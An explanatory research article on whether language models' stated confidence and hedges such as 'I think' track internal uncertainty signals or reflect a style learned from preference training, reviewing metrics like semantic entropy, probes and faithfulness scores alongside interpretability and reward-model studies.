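# Whether stated confidence in long model outputs reflects internal uncertainty or learned style

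## What stated confidence is and how it is compared with internal signals

Stated confidence is any expression of certainty or doubt in a language model's output, as a number or in words. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Ida Velling, an invented person, and gets this answer:

> Ida Velling was a Danish botanist. She was born in 1871. I think she studied in Copenhagen.

The model states two claims flatly and adds a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim, to the third, about Copenhagen. A reader with time to check only one fact would check that one. This is a good choice if "I think" depends on an internal signal that tracks how likely the claim is to be wrong, but not if the model has only learned, from its training text or from the people who rated its answers, that a biography sounds better with an "I think" near the end. Researchers disagree about which description fits current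 models, and the disagreement matters most for long outputs, where few readers check every claim.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. From the last layer's activations, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The next token is usually drawn at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. They then train it on sample answers and on preference data, which are pairs of responses marked better and worse. This second stage, called post-training, gives a chatbot much of its manner. It may also degrade the internal signals of uncertainty that a model would need to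 hedge truthfully. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points to growing evidence that these signals are well calibrated after the first stage of training and that post-training makes them worse.

### Internal signals

An internal signal is a quantity that researchers compute from a model's activations, token probabilities or repeated answers to estimate its uncertainty. The four in common use require different kinds of access to the model, and each measures uncertainty only indirectly.

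Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy at that position, in bits, is

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v).

Suppose that after "She was born in" the model gives 1871 a probability of 0.5, 1873 a probability of 0.3 and 1869 a probability of 0.2 (treating each year as one token). The entropy is then about 1.49 bits. If the model instead gave 1871 a probability of 0.95 and 1873 a probability of 0.05, the entropy would be about 0.29 bits. The calculation takes a single run of the model but requires its token probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) notes that the interfaces of leading commercial models often don't provide these. Entropy also mixes uncertainty about facts with freedom of wording. After "Ida Velling was", the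 model may divide its probability between "a", "born" and "one" even if it has no uncertainty about who she was.

Semantic entropy removes the variation in wording. The researcher puts the same question to the model many times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c),

where P(c) is the share of answers in group c. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey, describe the motive: a correct answer has many equivalent surface forms, and uncertainty should attach to the meaning. If twenty answers about Velling's birth contain ten for 1871, six for 1873 and four for 1869, the semantic entropy is again about 1.49 bits, however the sentences run. This version needs only the model's text and some way of judging sameness of meaning, usually a second language model. Versions that weight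 each group by the probability of its answers need token probabilities as well.

Sampling consistency also starts from repeated answers but attaches to one particular claim. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the model's confidence in a claim A, given k further answers with claims A₁ to Aₖ, as

conf(A) = 1 − (1/k) Σ 1[A contradicts Aᵢ],

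where the bracket counts 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. They use k = 20. In the Velling example ten of twenty answers give a different birth year, so confidence in 1871 is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if all ten dissenters agreed on 1873, although the semantic entropy would fall to 1 bit. The two measures also treat detail differently. If half the answers placed Velling's studies in Copenhagen and half in Denmark, a strict test of equivalent meaning would form two groups and report high entropy. No answer contradicts any other, though, so sampling consistency would be 1.0. Yona and colleagues chose contradiction for this reason, since models often add or drop detail from one answer to the next. The price of both measures is the extra generation.

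A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. In its linear form, as in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), it computes

p(correct) = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher collects many answers already marked right or wrong, records the activations, fits w and b, and tests the result on answers held back from the fitting. This takes access to the model's inner workings, and so in practice an open model or a developer's own, together with labelled examples. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives the reason for keeping the probe so simple: a more flexible classifier could succeed by drawing complicated boundaries that match no identifiable direction in the activations.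 A linear probe that works shows that the information is there in an easily readable form. Whether the model itself draws on that information when it writes "I think" is a separate matter, and no probe can settle it alone.

What a probe measures also depends on its labels. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* labels answers by correctness. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) labels questions by whether ten sampled answers varied in meaning more than the median, so its probes predict how consistent the model's answers are, regardless of whether they are true. Two studies can therefore both report a "confidence probe" but measure quantities that differ whenever a model is consistently wrong.

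### Requested scores, hedges and decisiveness

Stated confidence takes two forms, which researchers often discuss together. One is a score the model gives when asked. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) show a model a question and its earlier answer, then ask it to choose a confidence class. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) have models put a number from 0.00 to 1.00 after every sentence, in answers that are mostly 256 tokens or shorter. The other form is a hedge that appears within an answer, like the one in the Velling biography.

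Requested confidence scores and spontaneous hedges differ in timing. A requested score follows the claim, so the model can draw on the finished wording when it produces the number. The hedge "I think" comes before the answer "Copenhagen", so whatever drives the hedge must be available before the model writes the claim. Terranova and colleagues also found that requested numbers were worse calibrated than hedges on multiple-choice questions. Applying results about one form to the other therefore requires an assumption. Kumaran and colleagues studied answers that were typically a few tokens long and contained no hedging, which suited their purpose but leaves the spontaneous "I think" untested. Many experiments fall between these forms, with a prompt that tells the model to hedge where it is uncertain but lets it choose the wording and placement.

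To compare a hedge with an internal signal, a researcher has to turn words into a number. Yona and colleagues call the number decisiveness and define it as the probability that a reader would give a claim judging purely by the response:

dec(A) = Pr[A is true | response, question].

In practice, a second language model assigns the decisiveness value after seeing a few scored examples, and the researchers check its judgements against surveys of how people interpret probability words. We assume here that the flat sentences about Velling have a decisiveness of 1.0 and the "I think" sentence has a decisiveness of 0.6.

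The 0.6 is imprecise. Terranova and colleagues asked people for a lower and an upper bound on how confident a model sounded in short answers with various hedges. For English, the two bounds were 0.23 apart on average, and readers of different languages placed comparable expressions at different levels. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, raise the deeper problem that a model might use "I think" differently from people. If it wrote the phrase only when its sampling consistency was near 0.9, the phrase would be informative to anyone who knew this, even though ordinary readers would take it for doubt. They therefore compute a marker's internal confidence, which is the average sampling consistency of all the sentences in which a model uses a given hedge, and test whether that average is stable across tasks. Decisiveness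 is still the right measure of what a reader learns, but a model's private usage also matters when testing whether a hedge depends on an internal signal at all.

### Calibration and faithfulness

Stated confidence can agree with the facts or with the model's own internal signal. Calibration is agreement with the facts: of the claims that a model states at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) writes as

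ECE = E[ |E[Y | p] − p| ],

where p is the confidence and Y is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a false one. Researchers estimate it by sorting claims into bins of similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, normally with more weight on fuller bins. A bin with average confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.6 has a gap of 0.2.

A model can have a low ECE even if its scores don't separate true claims from false ones. Yona and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. AUROC measures how well scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. It is the probability that a random correct answer is ranked above a random incorrect one, and it ranges from 0.5 for a constant score,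 which is chance level, to 1.0 for perfect separation.

Faithfulness is agreement between stated confidence and the model's internal signal, whether or not the claim is correct. In a thought experiment, Yona and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is faithful but wrong because it has learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels. Similarly, suppose Velling was born in 1874 but every source in the training data gives 1871. The model answers 1871 in all twenty samples and states it without hedging. Decisiveness and internal confidence are both 1.0, so the statement is perfectly faithful although it is false. A model with many such beliefs would be badly calibrated, and forcing it to hedge them would improve its calibration but misrepresent its internal state.

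Conversely, stated confidence can be well calibrated without matching the internal signal. Suppose a model gives ten birth years, all worded at a decisiveness of 0.6. For five of them its sampling consistency is 1.0, and all five are correct. For the other five it is 0.2, and one is correct. Six of the ten claims are true, which matches the decisiveness of 0.6, so the ECE is zero. Yet the decisiveness differs from the sampling consistency by 0.4 on every claim. Sampling consistency separates the reliable dates from the doubtful ones, but readers can't see that difference in the wording.

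Yona and colleagues argue for faithfulness as a goal because it requires less of a model than calibration does. Calibration requires a language model to estimate whether its claims are true, although next-token training optimizes it for something else. Faithfulness requires only that the wording match a state the model already has. A faithful report doesn't help the reader if the underlying signal is worthless, and their definition allows for this, since "I am confident" then means that the model would probably give the same answer again. But faithfulness is still the relevant property for studying where hedges come from, because calibration alone could arise from a learned habit, such as always hedging the birth years of obscure botanists.

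Related work also uses "faithful" in other senses. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* calls a confidence statement faithful when the true answer is unsurprising given that statement, so its definition depends on what the true answer is. Studies of reasoning models call a written chain of reasoning faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

### Scoring the Velling biography

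For an answer with n claims, the faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues is 1 minus the mean absolute gap between decisiveness and internal confidence:

F = 1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|.

Say that one of the twenty repeated answers makes Velling a chemist, ten give another birth year and two have her studying elsewhere.

| Claim | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish botanist | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
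| Born in 1871 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Studied in Copenhagen ("I think") | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The gaps add up to 0.85, so their mean is about 0.28 and the score is about 0.72. That looks fairly good, even though the answer's only hedge is on the wrong claim. Moving "I think" to the birth year would raise the score to about 0.92. Deleting it would raise the score to about 0.78, so by this measure the misplaced hedge lowers the score compared with no hedge.

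The figure for the unhedged version shows why a plain average over many answers misleads. When a model always sounds certain, every decisiveness is 1 and F equals its internal confidence. A model with an average confidence of 0.8 then scores 0.8 without its wording tracking anything. Yona and colleagues therefore introduced conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which averages faithfulness evenly over confidence levels:

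cMFG = E[ F | conf = v ], with v uniform between 0 and 1.

Researchers sort answers into ten bins by internal confidence, take the mean faithfulness in each bin, and average the bins equally. A model that always sounds certain has a stated confidence of 1, so its faithfulness at internal confidence v is 1 − |1 − v| = v. The average of v from 0 to 1 is 0.5, and because the bins count equally, this score doesn't depend on how confident the model usually is. Papers compare their results with this baseline.

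The baseline does not hold for every kind of wording that ignores the internal signal. If a model gives all its claims the same decisiveness d, the same calculation yields 0.5 + d − d². That is 0.5 at d = 1 but 0.75 at d = 0.5, and a model that worded everything at 0.72 would score 0.70. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) interprets 0 as a sign of inverted wording, but a model whose decisiveness was always one minus its confidence would score 0.5, and no wording can bring the average below 0.25. Constant certainty thus produces a cMFG near 0.5, while a score of 0.7 may reflect some tracking or only a habit of moderate hedging. Distinguishing these requires a further check, such as the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

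The metric can also underrate models whose confidence is never low. Liu and colleagues describe a perfectly faithful model whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1.0. Six of its ten bins are empty, and if the researcher follows the common practice of filling them with 0.5, the model scores 0.7 instead of 1.0. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant, cMFG\*, that averages only over the range of confidence the model uses. This removes the penalty but also changes the baseline. Over the range from 0.6 to 1.0, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.8 on cMFG\*, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline for that version, and scores on the two versions are not comparable.

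### What length adds

Researchers developed most of these measures on short answers. Yona and colleagues tested theirs on factual questions with one claim per answer, and Yang and colleagues observe that experiments on uncertainty usually use trivia questions that can be answered in a word or short phrase. Longer outputs, such as a thirty-sentence biography or a reasoning trace (the long working text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer), add several complications.

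The simplest problem with scoring long outputs is that they contain many claims. If one of thirty claims is stated flatly when it deserved a hedge, a gap of 0.5 on that claim lowers the average score by less than 0.02. The boundaries between claims are also unclear. "Ida Velling was a Danish botanist" may be one claim or two, and in "I think she studied in Copenhagen and later taught there" the hedge may or may not cover the teaching. A closing remark that some details may be wrong applies to the whole text without identifying which claims are doubtful. Researchers avoid some of these decisions by scoring larger units. Liu and colleagues use sentences, and Gani and colleagues split reasoning traces at blank lines. But wording is still harder to judge in longer texts. Gani and colleagues found that their automatic judge of decisiveness correlated with human ratings at 0.88 on short hedged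 statements but at about 0.63 on longer texts.

Repeated long answers also often don't make the same claims in the same order, which the original version of sampling consistency assumes they do. For example, a second biography of Velling may discuss her herbarium and never mention where she studied. Liu and colleagues instead compare each sentence with each whole resampled answer and score inconsistency as 0 if the answer agrees, 1 if it conflicts and 0.5 if it does not address the point. A sentence that no other answer addresses therefore gets a confidence of exactly 0.5, but would get 1.0 under a rule that counted only contradictions. So in long text, a middling value can mean that the model's answers conflict, or only that its other answers covered different topics.

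Finally, later text depends on earlier text. Suppose the biography continues: "She entered university in 1890, aged about nineteen." Given a birth year of 1871, the age follows by simple arithmetic, and the model will reproduce it almost every time. Answers sampled from scratch, half of which start from another birth year, will often contradict it. Gani and colleagues handle this dependence by keeping the prompt and all earlier steps fixed for each step of a trace. They then sample ten continuations of up to 200 tokens and take the share that a judge finds consistent with the original step. To limit computation, they do this for at most twenty steps per trace. The result measures how stable a step is given the steps before it, so a confident deduction scores high even if the date it relies on is doubtful.

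Gani and colleagues compare this estimator with two others. DeepConf averages the negative log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, five in their experiments. A high value means confidence, because when one token dominates, the others have tiny probabilities. Recurrent Confidence Chain carries doubt forward from earlier steps. It uses activations to identify links between a step and the one before, averages the token probabilities that pass through those links, and mixes the result with the running total, giving weight 0.4 to the current step and 0.6 to the history. Under that rule, the doubtful birth year would lower the confidence of the sentence about Velling's age. The estimators handle dependence differently, and Gani and colleagues found that their results for identical traces differ substantially.

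### Three views of where the words come from

Kumaran and colleagues argue that stated confidence reports a self-evaluation that the model forms automatically as it answers and stores before anyone asks for it. In their survey, Yang and colleagues report a rival view, that models imitate how people express certainty in the training text, and preference data then shape that imitation into a style that raters like. A third view is that the model has a usable internal signal, but the signal gets distorted when the model puts it into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this with its finding that probes can read both accuracy and stated confidence from a model's activations, in directions almost at right angles to each other.

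## The view that stated confidence reads out a self-evaluation

The case for a self-evaluation rests mainly on experiments by Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They altered a model's activations and measured how its confidence score changed, mostly for answers a few tokens long. Unlike probes alone, such interventions can show that an internal signal drives the score.

### Computed on request or stored with the answer

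Kumaran and colleagues compare two hypotheses. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence only when asked for a score, using the question and the answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer automatically, stores the result in the activations next to the answer, and retrieves that result when asked for a score.

Both hypotheses predict sensible scores, so the scores alone can't distinguish them, but the way information moves through the model can. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from one token to another, and in these models the activations at a token can depend on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The main prompt contains a question, the model's own earlier answer and a line break, followed by instructions listing ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally the word "Confidence"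 and a colon. The next token the model writes is the start of its chosen class.

Suppose a model is asked when Ida Velling was born and answers "1871". The activations at the line break after "1871" can depend on the question and the answer, but not on the request for a score, which comes later. If those activations drive the score, the model formed at least part of its evaluation before the request. Activations at the final colon can't show whether it did, because they can depend on the request too.

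One weakness of the design is that the prompt opens by introducing a question and the model's earlier answer, which may itself lead the model to check that answer. The researchers argue that the activations at the line break are the same as if the model had just written the answer. That is true only if all the preceding text is the same, but the model originally wrote its answers after a different opening, which contained the confidence instructions. So the experiments test whether the model evaluates an answer before it is asked for its confidence, and only indirectly whether it does so during ordinary answering.

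### Interventions on Gemma 3 27B

Kumaran and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, as it answered trivia questions. They first built a steering vector from the difference in average activations between 25 answers the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All fifty answers were correct, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the confidence scores on new questions, and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break or at an earlier colon in the instructions.

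The researchers next used activation patching to test whether the state at the line break is enough to produce a confident score. They replaced the input for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about which answer the model was rating. Scores that had been high fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single token in a single layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the token after it. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the model computes its output directly from that token.

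The researchers also used ablation to test whether the scores depend on this state. They replaced the activations at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This partly disrupted the scores, again most strongly at layer 25, while the same change one token later had no effect.

These results left open the possibility that the line break only holds a copy of the answer, from which later tokens work out a score. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues moved activations at the line break from one question to another, using swaps between answers with similar ratings to control for the disruption that any foreign state causes. High-confidence answers got lower scores when they received the state of a low-confidence answer, and the opposite swap raised scores. The effect peaked at layer 26. A copy of another question's answer should have disrupted the model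 in both kinds of swap, rather than moving the score towards the donor's level.

Finally, the researchers traced the route by blocking attention between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon from attending to the question or the answer changed about 10% of scores, no more than in the control condition. Blocking it from attending to the line break changed about 21%, with the peak in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. This order of layers fits a path from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

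With the full prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break to the colon had no effect. The researchers suggest that the information reached the colon indirectly, through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. Blocking every later token from attending to the line break changed 20% of scores.

In the same experiment, 70% of scores changed when no token could attend to the answer, and 40% still changed when only the line break could. So a good deal of the information reached the score through tokens after the line break that attended to the answer directly, once the request had begun. Kumaran and colleagues call stored retrieval the dominant pathway, not the only one. There is strong evidence for some storage, because five different interventions point to the same token and the controls next to it show no effect. Effects of a fifth to a quarter are weaker evidence that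 stored retrieval is dominant.

### Replications, including one with long reasoning

The line break also mattered when Gemma stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and when it answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, showed the same pattern with weaker steering effects.

The replication closest to long output used Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral. The model wrote up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning and answer, then rated the short final answer. Restoring or swapping activations at the line break after the answer again shifted the score, but ablating them did not. Probes found that information about the coming score built up along the reasoning trace and was about as easy to read at the trace's last token as at the line break, which may explain why ablation had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues conclude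 that at the final colon, the model can retrieve this information directly from the trace.

This redundancy weakens the case for a self-evaluation in long outputs. Gemma's short answers contained no hedges, so its score could not have been based on them. A reasoning trace may contain many hedges, and the score that follows could depend on them. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few low scores to study.

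### First-order and second-order confidence

Showing that the model stores something before the request leaves open what it stores. To address this, Kumaran and colleagues use a distinction that Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw drew in the neuroscience of decisions. In a first-order system, the evidence that produces a choice also produces confidence in it. Such a language model would be confident in "1871" because it had given "1871" a high probability. In a second-order system, a partly separate process evaluates the choice after it is made. For example, a person who can't recall a name may guess one and then sense that it is wrong, using recognition to check recall.

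First-order confidence can be a good guide to whether an answer is right. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast, and measured the margin by which each model favoured one answer token over the other. Among equally difficult images, answers with larger margins were more likely to be right. Errors on easy images came with small margins, as expected if the margin reflects the strength of the evidence. A stated score that differs from token probability may therefore be departing from a good signal.

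Token probabilities explain little of the confidence Gemma states in its trivia answers. Kumaran and colleagues computed six summaries of each answer's token log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained another 38%. Intervening at the colon before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first token, did not change stated confidence. The researchers infer that stated confidence reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

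This is an inference by elimination. It rules out a simple readout of token probability, but thousands of activation values can carry information that six summaries can't, including the topic and the type of answer. A model that had learned to give low ratings to dates about obscure people would pass the same test. The 38% also comes from layer 40, well after the layers where changing the line break had the most effect, so it measures what a probe can read there rather than what the model uses. The ratings depend on the layout of the prompt too. Ratings given with the confidence instructions before the question correlated at only 0.63 with ratings given with the instructions after the answer.

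The supposed evaluation also didn't make the score more accurate. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens. The gap can be much wider in smaller models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of Gemma 3 4B, describes requested confidence scores as uninformative even where token entropy separates right answers from wrong ones far better. Kumaran and colleagues reply that a second-order evaluation can be biased, and that people also become more confident in an option once they have chosen it. The reply is fair, but it means that accuracy can't support the second-order reading, so the support has to come from what the evaluation lets a model do.

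### Deciding whether to answer

One such use is declining to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each. In the first round, the models had to choose an option. The researchers recorded two kinds of confidence in that choice: the option's token probability, rescaled to match accuracy, and a score the model stated in response to a separate prompt. The second round repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

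GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token-probability confidence from the first round predicted which questions it abstained on, with a standardized effect of 0.99, about ten times that of question difficulty, wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. The model abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. In a later round, the researchers told it to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. First-round confidence and the threshold then had effects of similar size on abstention.

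To test for a causal effect, they steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token before the answer. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical breakdown, they attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how much confidence the model required to answer. The 67.1% figure may partly reflect how they built the steering vector. They contrasted questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions on which it barely did, so the vector may partly encode a tendency to choose the abstention option rather than confidence.

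These results concern token probability, which is a first-order signal. Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token-probability confidence. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence predicted correctness less well. So stated confidence contains information relevant to the model's behaviour that token probabilities don't capture. Kumaran and colleagues say that this is consistent with second-order confidence but does not by itself establish it.

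The abstention study also complicates the account of timing. Before Gemma had chosen an option, its activations at the last token of the prompt already explained 39% of the variance in its later stated confidence. In the trivia study, interventions at the corresponding token had no effect. One difference is that a multiple-choice prompt lists the candidate answers, so the model can evaluate them before it chooses. Another is that the abstention result comes from probes and the trivia result from interventions.

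### Detecting errors

Error detection is the more direct test of a second-order system. Suppose a model always writes its most probable next token. The evidence that selected its answer can't also favour an alternative, but a separate evaluation can, so the model could use one to detect an error.

In Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. It then saw each answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. It judged 98% of its correct answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt, and the gain could not have come from lucky sampling because the model answered without random sampling.

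Stated confidence predicted these verdicts much better than token probability. Log-probability alone gave an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised it to 0.832. Among wrong answers, log-probability was no better than chance at predicting which the model would reject (0.481), while stated confidence reached 0.737. A probe at the line break after the answer did better than either. Simple features of the text, such as its words and length, gave only 0.564 for the verdicts overall, so a very shallow stylistic explanation is unlikely.

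However, a confidence score and a verdict are both the model's reports on its own answer. A general tendency to stand by certain answers would make the two agree, even if that tendency were unrelated to accuracy. Successful correction is a better test because it is checked against the facts. The model changed 856 wrong answers, and about a third became correct. The probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.614, against 0.475 for the model's scores, verdicts and log-probabilities combined. The advantage is small, but it suggests that the stored state contains some information about whether the model can produce a better answer.

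The researchers also repeated the patching experiment. Hiding the answer almost eliminated error detection, and restoring the line break at layer 30 recovered about 74% of it. Ablating the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. Ablating both did more damage in the middle layers than ablating the answer token alone. The results held for Qwen 2.5 7B. The answers in these experiments were typically one to three tokens long.

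### An estimate of truth or a readiness to commit

An internal state that drives a confidence score could encode how confident to sound rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. The steering experiment can't rule this out, because it built its vector by contrasting high and low ratings of equally correct answers. The swaps can't rule it out either, because a tendency to sound sure would transfer between questions just as an estimate of truth would.

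The lead author has since moved closer to this objection. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a later prompt, each model decided whether to give its answer to an imagined user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. Token-probability confidence showed no such difference. Results were similar for the four models that wrote reasoning traces first.

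The difference alone proves little, because a model that commits whenever its estimate of correctness is high enough will behave in line with that estimate even when the estimate is poor. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything that token-probability confidence could predict. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64 but predicted correctness at 0.49, which is about chance. Kumaran concludes that the score mostly reflects a readiness to commit to the answer.

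Alternatively, a model might estimate correctness, make mistakes, and use the same mistaken estimate for both the score and the decision. The subtraction would then leave the mistakes, which would predict the decision but not correctness. Kumaran points out that in some cases the remainder was linked to correctness in the wrong direction. Systematic mistakes could explain this, but random ones would not. The data can't easily distinguish a readiness to commit from a bad self-evaluation that the model consistently acts on.

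Activations in Gemma 4 31B show a similar pattern. A probe just after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had read anything about abstaining. A probe for correctness reached 0.66, and the two probes used directions almost at right angles. Kumaran suggests that training may reward signals that control "response style, caution, and abstention" without tying them closely to correctness. If so, the stored state affects behaviour, but part of what it encodes is the learned style described by the rival view.

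There is also evidence that processing just before the score affects it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that inflate the scores of wrong answers. They found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that act at the final token before the score. Steering those components cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-3B from 0.492 to 0.111 on one set of factual questions. This shows that a score can depend heavily on processing at that token, long after the line break. It doesn't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong, because lowering every inflated score by a similar amount could produce much of the improvement.

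Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment that would help here, though they had not run it. They would tell the model to respond "uncertainly" or "confidently" and check which internal states the instruction changes. If it changed only the state at the final colon, manner and evaluation would be separate stages. If it changed the state at the line break, that state would be at least partly about manner.

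### From a requested score to a hedge in a long answer

The later studies also did not test spontaneous hedges, because each required a score or a decision about a single answer. Even the reasoning models rated only their final answers, not their intermediate steps.

Where the model stores its evaluation of a claim affects which hedges in a long text could draw on it. In a biography of Velling, the model could evaluate each claim as it finishes it, and a later sentence could use the result, for example by adding that the birth year is uncertain. The "I think" before "Copenhagen" can't use that evaluation because the claim isn't finished yet. The closest tested equivalent is the colon before a trivia answer, where interventions left the score unchanged. The multiple-choice study suggests that some evaluation can happen earlier when the candidate answers are already in the text, but a biography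 doesn't list them. A hedge that precedes its claim would have to rely on either a forecast of the claim's accuracy or a cue in the text so far, such as the obscurity of the subject.

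## The view that hedging is a style learned from preference data

On the stylistic view, hedges normally depend on cues in the text rather than on any evaluation of the claim. The model learns from its training text where people tend to write "I think", and then learns from preference data how often raters like to see the phrase. A rater who compares two biographies of Ida Velling sees only the wording, not that the model was close to naming another university. The rater therefore can't reward a hedge for matching the model's uncertainty, except indirectly by knowing which claims are false.

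### From ratings to a reward model and a policy

Developers usually turn preference data into training in two steps. They first build a reward model, typically from a copy of the chatbot whose last layer they replace with one that outputs a single number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

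L = −E[ log σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) ) ],

where x is the prompt, y₁ the response the rater chose, y₂ the one the rater rejected, R the reward and σ the same function as in a linear probe. Applied to the gap between two rewards, σ gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first response. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The loss contains no information about why a rater chose a response. If hedged responses lose more often than they win, the reward model can reduce its loss by deducting something for "I think", even if the raters were objecting to errors that tend to accompany the phrase.

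The developers then train the chatbot, called the policy at this stage, to write responses that earn high rewards. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method, the policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the rated pairs without a separate reward model.

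### Early evidence of a bias against hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced the bias back through these stages. They tested nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023 on 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 prompts, 40 of which asked for some expression of certainty. Answers could run to 400 tokens. The models used boosters, phrases such as "I'm certain", in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%. Versions of the GPT and LLaMA-2 models from before the preference stage used more hedges than boosters.

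The researchers next tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, with responses built on 30 common phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements received an average reward of 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The researchers also counted the phrases in four datasets behind that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so the annotators disfavoured hedges without favouring boosters. In a separate experiment, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on boosted ones, which suggests that boosters gain little because plain statements already sound certain.

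The dataset counts are weak evidence that raters dislike hedging, because hedged answers may be worse. In the multiple-choice experiment, answers with hedges were correct 32% of the time and answers with boosters 53%, so a rater who cared only about accuracy would also reject hedged answers more often. This objection applies less to the reward-model test, where the phrase was the main thing that varied. That test also shows a far larger effect. Under the loss above, a reward gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements predicts that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, but the annotators showed only a slight preference for plain answers. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, because real pairs of responses differ in much more than a phrase.

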